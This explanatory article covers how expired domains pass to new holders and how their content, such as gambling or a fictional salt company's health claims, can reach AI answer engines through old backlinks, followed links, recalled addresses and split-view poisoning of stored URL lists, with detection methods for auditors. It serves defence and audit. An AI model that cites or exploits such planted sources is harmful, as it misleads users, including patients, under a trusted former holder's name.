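# Expired and re-registered domains as sources for AI answers

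## How a domain lapses and what the next holder inherits

A domain name, or domain, is the readable part of a web or email address, such as example.org. A holder registers a domain for one to ten years and must renew it to keep it. If the holder does not renew, the domain lapses, and after a waiting period somebody else can register it. Links on other websites, bookmarks and addresses stored in software still point to it, and the new holder decides what appears there. Answer engines, which are AI systems that search the web and write answers with citations, can then cite the new holder's pages as evidence. Digitaloft, a British marketing agency, found ChatGPT recommending casinos based on a page at the former domain of NVA, an arts charity that closed in 2018.

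Other closed charities' old domains have also carried gambling pages. Digital Royalty, a web agency, checked the web addresses of 1,000 charities that had left the Charity Commission's register in the previous four years and found gambling pages at 52 of them, according to Civil Society's *Some charities' websites used to promote gambling, analysis finds* (2026). It found 10 among 1,000 charities still on the register. Nominet, the registry for .uk, examined those ten and said most used domains that had expired and gone to a new registrant. This can also happen when a charity moves to a new domain. The Racing Post reported illegal gambling promotions at the old web addresses of a Bristol organisation for women suffering domestic violence and a support service for carers in the Highlands, after organisations of this kind had closed or changed domains.

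### Who controls a domain

The registrant is the person or organisation that holds the domain. A registrar is a company that registers domains for customers and bills them for renewal. The registry keeps the master database of all domains under one ending. IONOS's *Understanding Your Domain's EPP Status Code* gives the example of a customer who bought a .com domain from IONOS. The customer is the registrant, IONOS is the registrar, and Verisign, which runs .com, is the registry.

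ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates the domain system and accredits registrars, sets the rules for generic endings such as .com, .org and .net. National authorities run country endings such as .uk and .de and set their own rules.

### From expiry to release

A domain does not become available to others as soon as it expires. ICANN's *Expired Registration Recovery Policy*, which has bound registrars since August 2013, requires them to warn the holder about a month before expiry and again about a week before. If the holder has not renewed and the registrar has not deleted the domain, the registrar must send a third notice within five days after expiry.

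On the expiry date, the registry typically renews the registration for another year automatically and charges the registrar. The registrar gets a refund if it deletes the domain within a grace period, which gives it time to see whether its customer will pay. Nominet's *Domain Lifecycle* sets this period at 45 days for the generic endings that Nominet handles alongside .uk, while *Echoes of the Past* (Muzammil, Ansari and colleagues) gives 30 to 45 days as common. As a result, the public record may show an expiry date a year ahead even though the holder has not paid for the renewal.

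Once the registrar deletes the domain, a 30-day redemption period begins. The registry switches off the domain in the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates names into server addresses, so the website and email stop working. The former holder can still recover the domain through the registrar, usually for an extra fee. If they don't, the domain is pending deletion for five days. The registry then purges the name, and anyone may register it. ICANN's *EPP Status Codes* explains the labels for these stages in a domain's public registration data: "autoRenewPeriod", "redemptionPeriod" and "pendingDelete".

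ICANN illustrates part of its policy with a domain that expires on 1 October. With the full 45 days of grace, the rest of that domain's calendar looks like this:

| Date | Days after expiry | What happens | What the former holder can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 October | 0 | The registration expires | Renew |
| By 6 October | 5 | The registrar sends a third notice | Renew |
| 7 November at the latest | 37 | The registrar interrupts the website and email | Renew |
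| 15 November | 45 | The registrar deletes the domain and redemption begins | Redeem, usually for a fee |
| 15 December | 75 | Redemption ends and pending deletion begins | Nothing, as a rule |
| 20 December | 80 | The registry purges the domain | Compete with everyone else |

Many domains become available sooner. Gutterman (2018), writing for ICANN in *Do You Have a Domain Name?*, explains that a registrar may delete a domain as soon as it expires or offer a grace period of 1 to 45 days. If the registrar deleted the example domain on 1 October itself, anyone could register the name on 5 November.

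The interruption in early November is deliberate. ICANN requires at least eight days of it before a late deletion, and any page that the registrar shows in place of the site must say that the registration has expired and how to renew it. A holder who missed three emails may well notice that the website is down. But the interruption can also cut off the mailbox that receives the notices, if that mailbox is on the lapsing domain, so ICANN recommends that registrars ask for a second contact address on another domain. Domains also lapse for more ordinary reasons, such as when the person in charge of renewals leaves or when nobody notices that a domain used internally has stopped working. Infoblox, a security company that monitors DNS traffic, lost one of its own internal domains because it missed the emails. The new owner wanted $40,000 for it, and Infoblox declined. If a charity has dissolved,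 there may be nobody left to read the notices.

Expiration schedules vary among country domains, so each ending needs to be checked separately. GoDaddy's *Standard domain expiration timeline* excludes more than fifty endings from the registrar's usual schedule, nearly all of them country codes, including .uk. Infoblox notes that some country registries allow less time for recovery than generic ones, and that some offer no redemption period.

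### Two ways to a new holder

A domain changes hands whenever it passes to an unrelated holder. This can happen without a lapse, when a registrant sells an active domain. A lapsed domain usually changes hands in one of two other ways, which appear differently in the registration data.

On the first route, the domain goes through the whole calendar above, the registry purges it, and somebody registers it again, making it a re-registered domain. This can happen years later through an ordinary purchase, but it happens almost at once when several parties want the name. Specialist companies track domains close to deletion and send automated registration requests as the registry releases them, a practice known as drop-catching. Muzammil and colleagues cite measurements in which re-registration came less than one second after deletion. Most lapsed domains attract no such competition. In *Panning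 for gold.com*, Miramirkhani, Barron and colleagues (2018) judged the vast majority of expiring domains to be worthless, with a valuable minority that buyers want for the words in the name or the trust still attached to it. Not every buyer is hostile. Infoblox, which counted roughly 65,000 re-registrations a day in the first half of 2026, catches some domains itself to keep them away from criminals.

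The second route is the expiry auction, in which the registrar sells a lapsed domain before deletion. Gutterman writes that if the holder does not renew within the grace period, the registrar can delete the domain, auction it to a third party or move it into its own portfolio. At GoDaddy the example domain would go on auction on 27 October, 26 days after expiry. From 31 October an active bid would prevent the former holder from renewing. According to GoDaddy's auction timeline, the winner would become the registrant on 13 November (day 43), more than five weeks before the registry would have released the name. StatusCake's *Scott Rigsby Foundation Domain Grabbed by Gambling Website* describes a case in which GoDaddy auctioned the expired domain of a foundation set up by a double-amputee triathlete, and a gambling site took it.

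Auctions also give the former holder less time to recover a domain. Ascio's *Domain Auctions and Expirations* sets out terms under which the registrars Ascio and EPAG send eligible unrenewed domains to auction from 21 September 2026. EPAG, at least, used to delete them. The holder has 30 days after expiry to renew. After that, the holder can't recover the domain through a redemption period, because redemption follows deletion and the registrar never deletes the name.

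For anyone who later inspects the domain, the main difference between the routes is the creation date. A domain registered after deletion gets a new creation date, which Infoblox uses to count re-registrations. A domain that changes hands before deletion typically keeps its old one. The registrar Dynadot confirms in *If I win a domain in the Expired Auction* that the sale does not count as a new registration, because the central registry never released the name. A domain created on 1 February 2015 therefore still shows that date after the sale, and a casino promoter who won it at auction last month would hold a domain that appears to be more than eleven years old.

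Of the 52 charity addresses that served gambling, 41 had a new registration dated after December 2022. The other eleven may have passed through an auction or a private sale, changed hands earlier, or belonged to hacked sites, and the creation date alone cannot show which. In six of the 41 cases, the new registration came before the Charity Commission removed the charity from its register, so being on the register did not prove that a charity still held its domain.

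### What passes to the new holder

A link is a piece of text that names an address. It contains nothing about who held the domain when its author wrote it, and the same goes for a bookmark or a line in a configuration file. Whoever controls the domain receives the visit. With the registration, then, the new holder gets:

- The name, and the power to create any page address or mailbox under it, including ones that the former holder used.
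- The backlinks, which are links from other sites to the domain. They stay until somebody edits the pages that contain them.
- Visits from people who follow bookmarks, old documents or their own memory.
- Requests from software that has the address stored. Muzammil and colleagues describe a domain that used to deliver stylesheets and scripts to many other websites. It expired in July 2025 and now redirects to a site for unauthorised downloads from a social network, yet requests have kept arriving for thousands of its subdomains.
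- New mail to any address at the domain, once the new holder sets up a mail server.

A lapsed domain's email can be worth more than its website. *The Abandoned Side of the Internet* (Schlamp, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2014) describes the case of LinkTel, a company that had abandoned its business while blocks of internet addresses were still assigned to it. An attacker re-registered LinkTel's expired domain and gained control of its email addresses. A network provider accepted the attacker as the legitimate holder of the blocks and connected them, presumably after checking the attacker's email address against the contact in the public database. Spam went out from the blocks for months. When LinkTel recovered, the provider at first refused to act because the company could not disprove the attacker's claim.

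The new holder does not receive the old pages or mail, which sat on a server that the former holder owned or rented. Nor does the new holder take on the staff who wrote the pages, the trustees who answered for them, or the editor who would have taken down a mistake. Muzammil and colleagues describe a domain, first registered in 1998, that carried a golf club's website for nearly two decades. The same domain now carries an unrelated site that offers a modified slot-machine app for download.

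*Domain-Z*, a 2016 study by Lever, Walls and colleagues, named this mismatch residual trust, defined as the historical reputation of a domain that passes implicitly to a new owner. People and software still trust the domain, and links still point to it, because of its former holder. The study's cases extend well beyond websites. Benedictine University in the United States relied on an outside company's domain for part of its DNS service. That domain expired in 2012, a search marketing company bought it, and some of the traffic meant for the university, including email, went to an advertising site. The university's other DNS servers still gave the right answers, so the fault was intermittent and hard to notice. In another case, an unofficial source of multimedia software for the Debian operating system moved to a new domain and let the old one lapse. Strangers registered the old domain while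 many users' machines still had it on their list of update sources, and Debian's maintainers had to ask users to remove it by hand.

A new holder can also inherit a bad reputation. Infected machines may still contact a domain that once controlled malware. Lever and colleagues call this negative residual trust, and it could let the new holder revive an old infection.

They also tried to measure the abuse, and found 27,758 domains that appeared on public blacklists between 2009 and the time of the study, after they had expired and changed hands. These made up 8.7% of all the domains on those lists. The order of events fits abuse of residual trust but does not prove it, since some buyers may have wanted only the words in the name. Spending is better evidence of motive. The Hacker News' *Hackers Spend Nearly $7 Million on Expired Domains to Redirect Traffic* (2026) describes criminals who use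 such domains for the visitors and reputation that come with them. Those buyers were paying for the domains' history, since an unused name costs only a few dollars a year.

### Backlinks and answer engines

Search engines have treated backlinks as a measure of standing since the late 1990s. In PageRank, the method on which Google's founders built their search engine, each page passes on its score to the pages it links to. A council page that links to twenty local charities gives each one a twentieth of the score it passes on, so a link is worth most when it comes from a high-scoring page with few other links. A page's own score is the sum of the shares it receives plus a small fixed amount. Search engines now combine links with many other signals and do not publish the weights, so outsiders cannot tell how much one old link still counts. Digital Royalty, a web agency, told Civil Society that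 gambling sites want old charity addresses partly because councils, NHS services and universities link to them. This explanation does not come from a search company, but it is consistent with how PageRank works. When a charity's domain changes hands, the council page still links to it, and that link keeps adding to the score of whatever is now at that address, unless the search company discounts it.

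An answer engine adds a language model to a search. The model turns the user's question into one or more search queries, and a search index returns a ranked list of addresses with titles and short extracts. The system then opens some of those pages or uses stored copies, reduces them to plain text and places passages from them in the model's input next to the question. The model writes its answer from these passages and cites the addresses. Backlinks can thus affect which pages reach the model, and the user sees the domain name in the citation when deciding whether to believe the answer. The model's input contains text from the page as it stood when the system fetched it, which on a re-registered domain is the new holder's text under the old holder's name.

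## Tracing the route from a lapsed domain to an AI answer

Suppose a small medical charity, the fictional Northmoor Kidney Trust, used to publish advice on potassium at northmoorkidney.example/potassium. The page warned that many salt substitutes contain potassium, which people with kidney disease often have to limit. The charity closed in 2022 and its domain lapsed. This year a company that sells salt substitutes re-registered the domain and put up a page that calls its product safe for kidney patients. A patient now asks an answer engine whether salt substitutes are safe with kidney disease.

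The company's page can get into the model's input in four ways, and each makes different demands on it:

| How the page gets in | Same address path as the charity's page | Match with the question | Recent date |
|---|---|---|---|
| It ranks in a search | Needed if links to the old page are to help it directly | Needed | May help |
| The engine follows a link on an older page | Needed, unless the new holder redirects old paths | Needed | Matters little |
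| The model recalls the address from training | Needed only if the model recalls the full path | Needed | May help |
| A program downloads a stored address list again | Needed, unless the new holder redirects old paths | Needed once somebody asks a question | Not needed |

### Ranking through old backlinks

On the first route, the engine runs a search and the company's page ranks high in the results, partly because a hospital and a patient's blog still link to the address. The hospital added its link in 2016, when the charity ran the site. A ranking system that does not check whether the link is older than the change of ownership will count it in the company's favour.

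The PageRank formula makes this easy to see. It comes from Brin and Page's *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine*, which dates from 1998:

PR(A) = (1 − d) + d × (PR(T1)/C(T1) + … + PR(Tn)/C(Tn))

PR(A) is the score of page A. T1 to Tn are the pages that link to A, and C(T1) is the number of links on page T1. The damping factor d, usually 0.85, limits how much score passes through links.

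Take four pages. The hospital's kidney clinic links to the council's health page and to the charity's potassium page. The council and the charity each link back to the hospital. The patient's blog links to the charity, and nobody links to the blog. Start every page at 1, apply the formula to all four at once, then do it again with the new scores:

| Page | Links to | Score after round 1 | Score after round 2 |
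|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | Council, charity | 1.850 | 1.850 |
| Council | Hospital | 0.575 | 0.936 |
| Charity | Hospital | 1.425 | 1.064 |
| Blog | Charity | 0.150 | 0.150 |

A third round changes nothing, so these are the final scores. The charity's is 0.15 + 0.85 × (1.85/2 + 0.15/1) = 1.064. (Brin and Page wrote that all the scores add up to one. With the formula as they printed it, they add up to the number of pages, which is four in this case.)

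Now the salt company takes over the domain and keeps the page's link to the hospital. To score the page again, the search engine needs the scores of the hospital and the blog and the number of links on each. None of those has changed, so the page's score is still 1.064. The formula doesn't include the domain's holder or the page's text. If the company changed the outgoing link, the scores could change, but only because the pattern of links was different. If the hospital deleted its link, the page's score would drop to 0.28. If the search engine also ignored the blog's link, the score would drop to 0.15, the minimum.

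Current ranking uses many more signals, so this calculation cannot predict where the company's page would rank today. Even in 1998, Google also considered how close together the search words were on a page and how large they were. It also treated the words of a link as a description of the page it led to. If the hospital's link read "potassium advice for kidney patients", the company's page would have gained that description along with the score. *Characterizing Web Search in the Age of Generative AI* (Kirsten, Grosse Perdekamp and colleagues, 2025) lists diversity, recency and personalisation as further influences on search results.

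This route breaks if the search company removes the page from its index or discounts the old links. Search companies have had plenty of time to prepare. *A Survey on Adversarial Information Retrieval on the Web* (Farooq, 2019) listed buying expired domains as a known spam technique, and Google has a spam rule about expired domains. Farooq also wrote that certain search engines rank older domains higher. Where that is still true, a domain that kept its creation date through an expiry auction would benefit.

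### Which pages answer engines select

How much the old links help depends on how answer engines choose their sources. *What Drives AI Citations?* (Chen and Koudas, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence. Chen and Koudas collected 158,099 answers to commercial questions over 90 days, then resubmitted the questions through the ChatGPT and Gemini APIs to see what the engines searched for. ChatGPT consulted 26 pages per question on average and cited three. It cited 43.8% of the pages at the top of its own results, but only 3.5% of those at ranks 11 to 20. All 22,315 addresses it cited had come from its searches. To be cited, the company's page therefore has to appear in ChatGPT's search results, preferably near the top. Of the page features tested, only a title or paragraph similar to the users' questions was reliably associated with more citations.

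Backlinks mattered too, though much more for Gemini than for ChatGPT. Chen and Koudas compared pages on the same website and found that an increase of one standard deviation (a measure of spread) in the number of linking websites went with 33.7% more citations from Gemini and 3.7% more from ChatGPT. Links affected which pages the search found, but not which of those pages ChatGPT then cited. Chen and Koudas counted the links after the citations, so some links may have resulted from the attention the citations brought.

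Marketing companies report larger effects. Deda (2025), in *How to optimize for ChatGPT*, examined 129,000 domains and found that those with links from more than 32,000 other domains were 3.5 times as likely to appear among ChatGPT's citations as those with up to 200. Seer Interactive's *What If the Best GEO Strategy Is the One You Stopped Investing* reports a rank correlation of about 0.69 between the number of backlinks and visibility in citations. Both figures compare whole websites, which can mislead because websites with many links also tend to have well-known names and better pages. Chen and Koudas, for example, found that pages with a block of frequently asked questions seemed to earn 18.1% more citations across websites, but the advantage disappeared when they compared pages within the same site. A company that re-registers a closed charity's domain gets the links but not the organisation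 that earned them, so comparisons across websites probably overstate what the company gains.

Other results point the other way:

- Green Flag Digital, a marketing agency, analysed 479 pages that ChatGPT cited often in September 2026. Domain Rating, a commercial score for the strength of a domain's backlinks, no longer had a detectable effect, although it had predicted citations in October 2025. The number of backlinks still did, with ten times the links going with about 10% more citations.
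- In Seer Interactive's *STUDY: What Drives Brand Mentions in AI Answers?*, backlinks had a weak or neutral relationship with how often 10,000 GPT-4o answers mentioned a brand. A mention needs no source, so this does not contradict the agency's findings on citations.
- Chen and Koudas found that a website's overall authority went with 12.1% more citations per standard deviation in a market of large internet providers, but had no effect among small software vendors.

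Several studies measured popularity by traffic, which is related to backlinks but not the same. Grossman, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*, ran 11,500 queries through Google Search, Gemini and AI Overviews, the summaries that Google places above its results. The first source came from one of the thousand most popular websites for 52.7% of queries in ordinary search, 40.0% in AI Overviews and 32.6% in Gemini. When all sources were counted, the share from these websites was only 1.3 percentage points lower in AI Overviews than in ordinary search. *The Rise of AI Search* (2026) also reports a small gap, with 23.3% of the domains in AI Overviews outside the top million, against 21.2% in ordinary results. In *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines* (2025), all the AI search engines except ChatGPT tended to return less popular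 domains than traditional ones did. A small domain such as the charity's may therefore be at less of a disadvantage in an answer engine than in ordinary search, even if its old links count for less.

It is also unclear how closely Google rankings match the pages that AI answer engines retrieve or cite. Search Engine Land reports a study by Kevin Indig in which ChatGPT cited 43.2% of the pages that ranked first in Google. But Chen and Koudas found that 97% of the pages ChatGPT retrieved were missing from Google's top 50 for the same searches, although about half came from websites that did appear there. The studies differ in their questions and methods, and it would be unwise to take a page's disappearance from Google as proof that no answer engine can find it.

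The company may benefit from having a newer page than the charity's, which would be years old by now. Law (2025), in *New Study*, analysed 17 million citations and found that the pages ChatGPT cited were 958 days old on average, compared with 1,416 days for Google's ordinary results. Pages cited in AI Overviews were slightly older, at 1,432 days. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Shift*, found a proportionally wider gap for questions about cars, where the median page was 148 to 217 days old in three answer engines and 493 days old in Google. But they could date fewer than half of the Google pages, so the size of that gap is uncertain.

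Newer pages may also be better, so isolating the effect of the date requires an experiment. In *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?*, Fang, Tao and colleagues (2025) added invented publication dates to text passages and asked seven language models to rerank them. Every model moved newer-looking passages up. The average date of the top ten became 0.8 to 4.8 years more recent, depending on the model and the test collection, and some passages moved by dozens of places. Larger models were less affected, but all seven were from 2023 or 2024. In the 2026 data from Chen and Koudas, older pages had slightly fewer citations, though the effect did not pass all of their tests. Deda found little advantage for brand-new pages but a clear one for recently updated pages, which averaged 6.0 citations compared with 3.6 for the rest. A recent date on the company's page probably helps somewhat if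 the page is about the right subject.

### Following a link on an older page

The patient's question might instead bring up a 2018 health magazine article that mentions the charity's potassium advice and links to it. If the engine opens the link for more detail, it gets the company's page. This can happen even if the page doesn't rank in search, and removing it from a search index would not help if the engine fetches pages live. Nothing on this route compares the current page with the one the magazine's author saw, though a 2018 snapshot could make that possible.

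The engine requests the exact address in the link, so it gets an error if the company has neither put anything at /potassium nor redirected visitors from there. The route also fails if the magazine repairs its usurped link, or if the engine only reads pages that its own searches return.

That last restriction may be common. In tests by Chen and Koudas, every address that ChatGPT cited had appeared in its search results, so following links added no cited sources that the searches had missed. The tests used commercial questions and a small model, GPT-5.4 nano. An agent that spends an hour researching a medical subject has many more chances to open links, and it is not known how often these lead it to a re-registered domain.

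### Recalling an address from training

A model trained on web pages from before 2022 may have seen the charity's web address in hospital leaflets, forum posts and news stories. It can include that address in a search or try to open it. Neither the training data nor an ordinary search shows whether the domain has since changed owners, so the missing step is to check the current registration data before the engine treats the address as the charity's.

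ChatGPT now often limits a search to one website by adding "site:" and a domain name to the query. Search Engine Journal's *What We Can Learn From Evolving ChatGPT Fan-Out Queries* reports data from the analytics company Peec AI, in which the share of such searches rose from about 0.3% to 23% when ChatGPT 5.6 became the default. Another analyst, who collected queries through the programming interface, found a share of 64%. The article suggests that OpenAI may do this to keep out spam, though lower cost would explain it too. The method works badly if the model has the wrong domain. The analyst Malte Landwehr saw ChatGPT search census.com, a parked domain that was for sale, for information on a start-up called Census, whose website is getcensus.com. The same could happen with the kidney charity without any mistake by the model, because northmoorkidney.example was the right address when the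 model learned it.

The model's familiarity with a website can also help the page later, when the model chooses what to cite. In the tests by Chen and Koudas, 47% of ChatGPT's citations went to websites that the model named for the same question without searching. The figure was 25% when they compared the citations with websites named for a different question. Among pages at the same rank, those from familiar websites had 1.6 times the odds of being cited, though some of those websites may have had better pages.

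A small charity may be too obscure to appear in an AI answer. Among the small software vendors that Chen and Koudas tracked, ChatGPT's model named each one for only 2% to 16% of questions, while Gemini's named each for 60% to 96%. The subject of the question also matters. According to Search Engine Journal, ChatGPT tends to cite official sources for health and legal questions, and it cited only .gov domains in one batch of about 20 legal questions. That pattern would keep the salt company out, but the batch was small and on a different subject, and Grossman and colleagues found that Gemini and AI Overviews cite government and educational institutions less than ordinary search does. A search limited to the charity's domain also returns nothing if the search index no longer contains the site.

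### Downloading a stored list again

Suppose a hospital built its own assistant for patients in 2021. A nurse read and approved 300 web pages, including the charity's page on potassium. The hospital saved the addresses, and every month a program downloads the pages again and replaces the old text. After the domain changes hands, the next download puts the company's text in the assistant's collection, where it counts as approved by the nurse.

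The hospital never compares the new text with what the nurse read, though it could do so with a content hash, a short fingerprint that changes whenever the file changes. The company's page only has to load at the stored address and contain a passage close enough to a patient's question for the assistant to select it. It doesn't need backlinks, a search ranking or a recent date. Lists of web addresses for training data have the same weakness, and changing a page after the list's curator has looked at it is called split-view poisoning.

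Removal from Google's index does not affect this route. The route stops working if the download fails, if someone reviews changed pages before the assistant uses them, or if the hospital keeps the approved text and stops downloading the pages.

### When the model has other information

The company's claim may reach the model's input and still not appear in the answer. The engine may have found other pages with warnings about salt substitutes, and the model's training data probably included such warnings. The model may also answer without searching. Kirsten and colleagues asked 249 questions about capital cities, and GPT-4o with an optional search tool answered all of them correctly without opening a page.

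Better sources protect AI answers less than one might expect. *Synthetic Web* (Shah and Ozgur, 2026) tested this with collections of invented articles, placing one false article at the top of the first search's results. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 65.1% to 18.2%, even with unlimited searches and true articles available. The models seldom searched further when sources disagreed, and they gave wrong answers with high confidence. But the models date from 2024 and 2025, and the study excluded questions that GPT-5 could usually answer from memory, so the result applies better to a little-known disease than to a widely repeated warning about potassium.

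Prior knowledge seems to make a model's answers more stable on familiar subjects. Chen and colleagues swapped the names of two products throughout the sources given to GPT-4o and asked it to rank the products again. The average change was 2.6 places for well-known products and 4.6 for obscure ones. However, search can also make a model's answers less cautious. In *SafeSearch* (2025), giving an agent access to Google changed 46 of 1,000 yes-or-no answers. In most of those cases, the agent became more willing to accept a risky treatment, often because of unreliable pages such as personal blogs.

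The charity's old name may influence the model less than it influences the patient. When Chen and Koudas revealed the publishers of otherwise identical texts, the models' rankings changed only 1.3 to 1.6 times as much as when the researchers repeated the same prompt. But in *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open-weight models conflicting facts and found that the models favoured government sources, then newspapers, over private individuals and social media users. Repeating the weaker source's claim could reverse this preference. A health agency's warning may therefore not outweigh the salt company's claim if that claim appears on several websites.

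### Other kinds of planted source

Misleading pages also reach answer engines in ways that do not involve a lapsed domain, and these need different checks. If someone hacks a charity's website and adds pages, the charity still holds the domain, so its registration data look normal and its staff can remove the pages. The holder of a live website may also knowingly sell space for a casino guide. A lookalike name such as northmoor-kidney.example is a separate registration without the old backlinks, and an auditor can detect it by comparing it letter by letter with the real address. An invented domain, which a language model has made up and somebody may later register, has no former holder whose trust it could inherit. In the kidney charity's case, the address matches the original exactly and the company is its legitimate registrant, so an auditor has to check the domain's history.

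## Checking whether a domain has changed hands

An auditor first checks the domain's creation date. Anyone can find it in the registration data, the public record of a domain's registrar and dates, through WHOIS or its successor, RDAP. The auditor compares it with the dates of the page that cites the domain and of the earliest snapshot, a stored copy of a page in a web archive such as the Wayback Machine. If the creation date is later than the citation, somebody has re-registered the domain since the author linked to it.

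### Comparing three dates

For the fictional Northmoor Kidney Trust, an auditor might collect these dates:

| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 4 June 2011 | Earliest snapshot of the charity's site | Web archive |
| 18 May 2016 | The hospital publishes its page with the link | The hospital's page |
| 9 January 2022 | Last snapshot of the charity's potassium page | Web archive |
| 12 March 2026 | Creation date of the domain | Registration data |
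| 2 April 2026 | First snapshot of the salt company's page | Web archive |

The current registration began on 12 March 2026, but the hospital linked to the domain in 2016, so an earlier registration must have ended. The 2011 snapshot is enough to support the same conclusion. The snapshots also show that the content changed between January 2022 and April 2026.

The citation date matters because a domain can change hands more than once. Muzammil and colleagues found more than 210,000 domains with at least two re-registrations behind them, and one with 21. An auditor therefore needs to know which holder the hospital linked to:

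| Order of the dates | What it means for the hospital's link |
|---|---|
| Snapshot 2011, citation 2016, creation 2026 | The domain has a new registration since the citation, so the link needs checking |
| Snapshot 2011, creation 2014, citation 2016 | The re-registration came before the citation, and the hospital linked to the site under its current registration |
| Creation 2010, snapshot 2011, citation 2016 | Nobody has re-registered the domain since 2010, though it may have changed hands through a sale |

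Web pages often keep their first publication date after an edit. If the hospital added the link in April 2026 to a page dated 2016, the comparison would wrongly suggest that the domain had changed hands. An older snapshot of the hospital's page that already contains the link rules this out. A journal article or a printed leaflet has a more reliable date.

Many domains have no snapshots. Miramirkhani and colleagues compared about 99,000 domains re-registered immediately after deletion with 874,000 that nobody registered for two months. The Wayback Machine had records for 10.8% of the re-registered domains and 3.2% of the others. Sites that hospitals and universities cite are probably better archived. Where no snapshot exists, a citation that predates the domain's creation date is enough to show a re-registration.

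The expiry date is less useful. Lauinger, Onarlioglu and colleagues (2016), in *WHOIS Lost in Translation*, tracked 7.4 million domains under five endings and found that only the .org registry marked automatic renewals in its records. Under the other four, you could not tell from a single lookup whether the holder had paid for the year that automatic renewal adds. A dead website does not prove that a domain has lapsed either. About 324,000 of the 5.3 million .com domains in the sample had dropped out of the registry's list of active names without expiring.

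Auditors also need to repeat the check. Infoblox describes a domain that used to deliver content for a marketing service. The domain lapsed after a larger company bought the start-up behind it. Major media websites had embedded addresses on the domain, and for years these returned nothing. In February 2026 a criminal group registered the domain and began sending the websites' visitors to malware. An auditor who checked in 2025 would have found a broken address and no new holder.

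### What the creation date can miss

The comparison would not reveal an expiry auction or a private sale that left the old creation date in place.

*Game of Registrars* (Lauinger, Chaabane and colleagues, 2017) provides figures for estimating how often a domain changes hands but keeps its old creation date. The study tracked expired domains from 28 days of auctions and deletions in the summer of 2016. About 70,600 .com domains listed on four auction platforms kept their old creation dates, while 334,300 deleted .com domains had been registered again by mid-December. Some of the 70,600 were late renewals by the original holders, but the researchers thought these were few. If all of them were sales, checking creation dates would have missed about one in six of these changes of ownership. However, the lists did not cover every auction, and private sales of active domains would add to the number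 missed.

ICANN requires the registries of generic endings to publish creation dates, but Infoblox reports that many country registries do not. For domains without a published date, an auditor has to rely on snapshots and the secondary signs described below.

Comparing the holder's name before and after a suspected change would settle most cases, but registration data seldom include it now. *From WHOIS to WHOWAS* (2021) explains that the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, covers the names and addresses in these records, and that ICANN responded with a temporary specification for handling them. Privacy services hid many holders' names even before the law took effect. Lauinger and colleagues cite an estimate that more than 20% of domains used such a service in 2014.

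A domain with a new creation date may still belong to its old holder. A charity's trustees might miss every renewal notice, lose the domain and then register it again. Muzammil and colleagues consider this uncommon, because holders get several chances to renew before deletion, but they could not verify this for the domains they studied. For a single domain, an auditor can compare the current site with the last snapshot from before the domain lapsed. A match is reassuring but doesn't prove that the holder is the same, since a stranger can copy old pages from an archive. Phoning the organisation is safer, using a number from an official register rather than the website.

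Rules based only on a domain's creation date will also reject some legitimate sites. *What Gets Measured Gets Managed* (2025) describes an automated rule that blocks files from every domain registered after a set date, which would include the domain of a charity founded last month.

### Secondary signs

When the dates are missing or inconclusive, an auditor can look for other changes. The most obvious is a topical break, which is a sudden change in what a domain is about. Muzammil and colleagues give the example of weavingroom.com, which had carried a site about books on clothing since 1998 and now promotes football betting in Vietnam. Each sign also has innocent explanations:

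| Sign | What to compare | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Topical break | Subject of the old and new pages | The organisation changed its work, or somebody hacked its site |
| Gap in snapshots | Dates of the archive's copies | The archive did not visit, or the site blocked it |
| New name servers | Past and current DNS records | The holder moved to another hosting company |
| New language or template | Text and layout of old and new pages | The holder redesigned or translated the site |
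| Expired security certificate | Past certificates for the site | The holder forgot to renew it |
| Sharp loss of backlinks | Number of linking pages over time | A large site that linked there closed |
| Advertising placeholder appears or disappears | Old and new home pages | The holder has not built a site yet, or has just finished one |

The certificate, backlink and placeholder signs come from *DomainHarvester* (2024), which describes a system for compiling a list of trustworthy domains. The system rejects a domain if its site ever used an expired certificate, if it lost more than half its backlinks, or if its home page was an advertising placeholder in either of the last two weekly checks. These rules suit a list that must contain no doubtful domains, but an auditor who applied them to a hospital's references would reject many good references.

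A change in a domain's name servers, the machines that hold its DNS records, can help date a lapse in its registration. In the Benedictine University case, Lever and colleagues found that the outside domain's name servers changed on 25 October 2012 to two under pendingrenewaldeletion.com, which the registrar used for domains in the last stages before deletion. Anyone with historical DNS records could date the problem to that day.

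Lever and colleagues also wrote an algorithm, Alembic, that looks for changes of hands using DNS records alone. It takes a date and compares the records just before and just after it, for example seven days on each side. It then adds up three scores between 0 and 1:

- The first score measures how far the server addresses differ. It is one minus the number of addresses that appear in both periods, divided by the number that appear in either. A domain that used addresses A and B before the date, and B and C after it, has one shared address out of three and scores 0.67.
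- Another score compares how often people and software looked up the domain. It is one minus the p-value of a statistical test of whether the average volume changed.
- The last score comes from a DNS record that names the main name server and a contact email address. A complete change in either one adds 0.5.

The algorithm repeats this for each date with records, and the date with the highest total is the most likely time that the domain changed hands. The method relies on buyers rarely getting a domain's old server address and name servers along with the domain. It works best when the new holder uses different companies. Lauinger and colleagues pointed out in 2017 that a domain sold at an expiry auction may stay with the same registrar or hosting company, so that its DNS records barely change. Alembic may therefore be weakest at detecting sales that don't show up in the creation date either.

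A sudden change of topic can also mean that the original holder still has the domain but has lost control of the website. *A Longitudinal Study of Recently Observed Malicious Domains* (Mashood and Nabeel, 2026) examined about 1.52 million domains that at least five security scanners had flagged between January and May 2026. Attackers had created 89.3% of them, and the remaining tenth or so were existing sites that attackers had compromised. An auditor who finds casino pages on a charity's domain should therefore check the registration data before reporting that the charity has lost the domain.

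### Honest buyers

Domains often change hands harmlessly, as when companies merge, investors buy names to resell, or new organisations want a name that somebody else has given up. Moore and Clayton studied what became of the websites of closed US banks in *The Ghosts of Banking Past* (2014). According to Geeks are Sexy's *Defunct Bank Domains Need Protection, Researchers Argue* (2014), the closed banks had controlled 2,302 domains, and banks still owned 46% of them, usually because one bank had taken over another. Other people were using around a third, but only a handful of domains served outright malicious purposes. Muzammil and colleagues cite this study as finding that malicious actors re-registered 33% of expired bank domains, but they appear to count every new user as malicious.

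Infoblox could not reliably determine what happens to re-registered domains in general. A new registrar may mean that the domain has a new user, or that an investor is moving a portfolio of domains. A buyer who plans to use the domain may leave a placeholder page up for weeks, and an investor's temporary page may look like an ordinary website.

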